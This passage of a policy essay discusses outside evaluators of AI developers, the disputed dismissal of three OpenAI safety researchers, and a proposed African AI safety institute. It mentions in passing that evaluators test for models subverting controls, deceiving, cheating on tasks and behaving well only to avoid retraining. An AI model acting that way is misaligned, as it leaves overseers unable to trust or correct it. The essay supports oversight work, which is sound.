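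### What the evaluators are looking for

Apollo Research will study whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will check whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside the models. OpenAI says these first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use", which is before the public can use them. None of the four scopes covers language, region or harm in a particular place.

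Among Anthropic's outside evaluators, Accenture comes closest to being able to notice failures in ordinary use. It will evaluate models and test their safeguards, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Accenture's knowledge of how enterprises use AI will inform the work. That knowledge might help it notice such failures, though the customers of a global consultancy are mostly companies and governments rather than small health charities.

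None of the chosen organisations has its headquarters in the Global South. Accenture has a very large workforce in India, but Faculty, a specialist AI business founded in London, leads Accenture's work with Anthropic.

Even an evaluator with a wider scope would miss some harms when working from inside a developer's office. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said at a conference in October that someone who tests only an AI agent's model may miss the effect of the software around it, according to EconoTimes. The same problem arose at Penda Health's clinics, where warnings about a sick infant did not appear reliably on the officer's screen. Examining GPT-4o would not have revealed this.

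Evaluators inside a company could, however, check what happens to reports from outside. They could sample complaints about model behaviour, measure how long a report in Tigrinya waits compared with one in English, and find out how many reports led to a change in training. Anthropic says that embedded evaluators can verify whether a company keeps its safety commitments, so if a company promised to answer reports, they could verify that too.

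### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

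Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Both accounts may be partly true, since staff can break a genuine confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator. Either way, the dispute matters to charities, because the Trusted Partners with the best results at Meta were often those who could message a contact privately. An engineer at an AI company who tells a charity over Signal that the Tigrinya fix has slipped to next year is also sharing internal information. That engineer may now hesitate to do so, and the charity can do little to protect them.

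A written agreement could say which employees may talk to the charity, what they may share and who takes over when they leave. OpenAI's pilot has restrictive rules of this kind. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Under these rules, employees don't have to guess what the company allows, but the company knows who is talking, which may discourage them from sharing bad news.

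### Who should choose the evaluators

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke METR's authority, while a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. Gyges also cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Financial auditors must follow stricter independence rules.

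A company that picks its own evaluators may also end up with ones that mainly serve its purposes. Goodfire's main audience, for instance, is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work.

METR's record counts against the strongest version of this argument. METR refuses money from frontier companies and donations from their employees. Its November report was uncomfortable for Anthropic and prompted calls for new regulation. So an evaluator that a company has chosen can still publish unwelcome findings, at least when its income comes from elsewhere and it can disclose what the company removed.

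The developers also have fairly good reasons for wanting to choose their evaluators. Evaluators see information that could help criminals if it leaked, along with commercial secrets about computing and training. They also need to know how tests can mislead, for example when a model behaves well only to avoid being retrained. Some work needs equipment that few outsiders have. When OpenAI estimated how dangerous malicious users could make its open model gpt-oss, it asked outsiders to review the method rather than repeat the experiment.

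These reasons support screening evaluators more than they support letting developers choose them. A public body could keep a list of qualified organisations and assign one to each developer, which could object on security grounds. Companies choose their own financial auditors, but auditors must meet legal requirements, and regulators can punish one who is too lenient with a client. Nothing similar exists for AI yet. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

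The developers' reasons are weaker still for a regional group that tests models anyone can already buy, because it would have few secrets to leak. The group may even be better qualified, since grading a Tigrinya discharge note takes a physician who reads Tigrinya, and an expert on deceptive models is unlikely to be one.

The gpt-oss review also set a useful precedent for answering reports. OpenAI says the reviewers' feedback led it to change its method. It published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had not adopted the others. A regional group could ask for the same treatment without access to unreleased models. It could also ask for a route of appeal like Transluce's. If Transluce can't resolve a dispute with its contact, it can go to OpenAI's executives and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its unredacted report.

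### An African safety institute

Orembo proposes a safety institute under the African Union that would pool scarce expertise from the continent's 54 countries and include civil society groups. Orembo does not specify the institute's budget or powers, but the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI give some idea of what it would need.

The institute could start with much less access than METR has. To find the insecticide error, it would need an ordinary paid account, a set of medical sentences and physicians to grade the answers. A safe harbour would protect it while it ran automated tests. Seeing new models a few weeks before release would also help, because the developer could then fix an error before any patient read it. If the institute tested with patients' real questions, it should ask the developer not to store them, which OpenAI has agreed to with some outside testers.

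Early access gives the developer a say over what the institute publishes. The institute could therefore put early access under a separate contract, so that a dispute about an unreleased model can't delay a warning about one that clinics already use.

Grading might be one of the larger running costs. Suppose the institute asks a model 500 questions in each of 30 languages, and two native speakers spend three minutes each on every answer. That takes 1,500 hours, or $30,000 at $20 an hour. Testing five models four times a year would cost $600,000, not counting the salaries of permanent staff or the cost of writing new questions. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, so the grading would cost about 0.3% of Anthropic's average annual share. Thirty languages would still leave out most of the roughly 2,000 spoken in Africa.

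A developer could easily afford to fund the whole institute, but the institute would then depend on a company it was testing. It could instead follow METR, which is funded by donations from foundations and individuals, money from the UK's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office.

Legal standing would be the hardest part. The African Union can't simply order a foreign company to hand over a model. It works largely through treaties that its members have to ratify, and its convention on cybersecurity and data protection, adopted in 2014, came into force only in 2023. Until members passed laws of their own, the institute would depend on developers' consent. Orembo notes that existing national safety institutes also rely on voluntary arrangements for access to models.

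Kenya could begin sooner. It belongs to the international network of safety institutes and took part in its joint test. Kenya's Communications Authority runs a regulatory sandbox, where new services are tried out under supervision. The authority could use the sandbox to require a health charity to test its translations before launch, though the charity would have to do the testing instead of the model's developer. Orembo says Kenya still needs the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier models.

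India is in a stronger position. It announced an AI safety institute in 2025, organised as a network of research institutions, and groups such as Karya can already write and grade tests in Indian languages. Its IT ministry showed in the Grok case that it can get a company to respond. If the institute sent the ministry the test questions that a model failed, and the ministry set the developer a deadline to respond, India would have a working channel without waiting for a new treaty.

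Without such backing, an institute may produce good evidence that changes little. METR had far better access than an African institute could expect, and Anthropic broadly agreed with its conclusions, but METR could not make the company act on them. Even Singapore's government-backed red-teaming challenges had no documented effect on frontier models.

But an institute's results could help someone who does have leverage, such as a health ministry or the Gates Foundation. If ten ministries refused to use any medical translation service in a language where it had failed the institute's tests, developers would have a commercial reason to read the results. A ministry could also suspend the use of AI for Tigrinya discharge notes alone, instead of blocking a whole chatbot as Indonesia did.

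An institute that answers to the African Union's member states might be too lenient on those states' systems. The civil society groups that Orembo wants to include could counter this, as long as they keep the right to publish findings that the institute would rather leave out.
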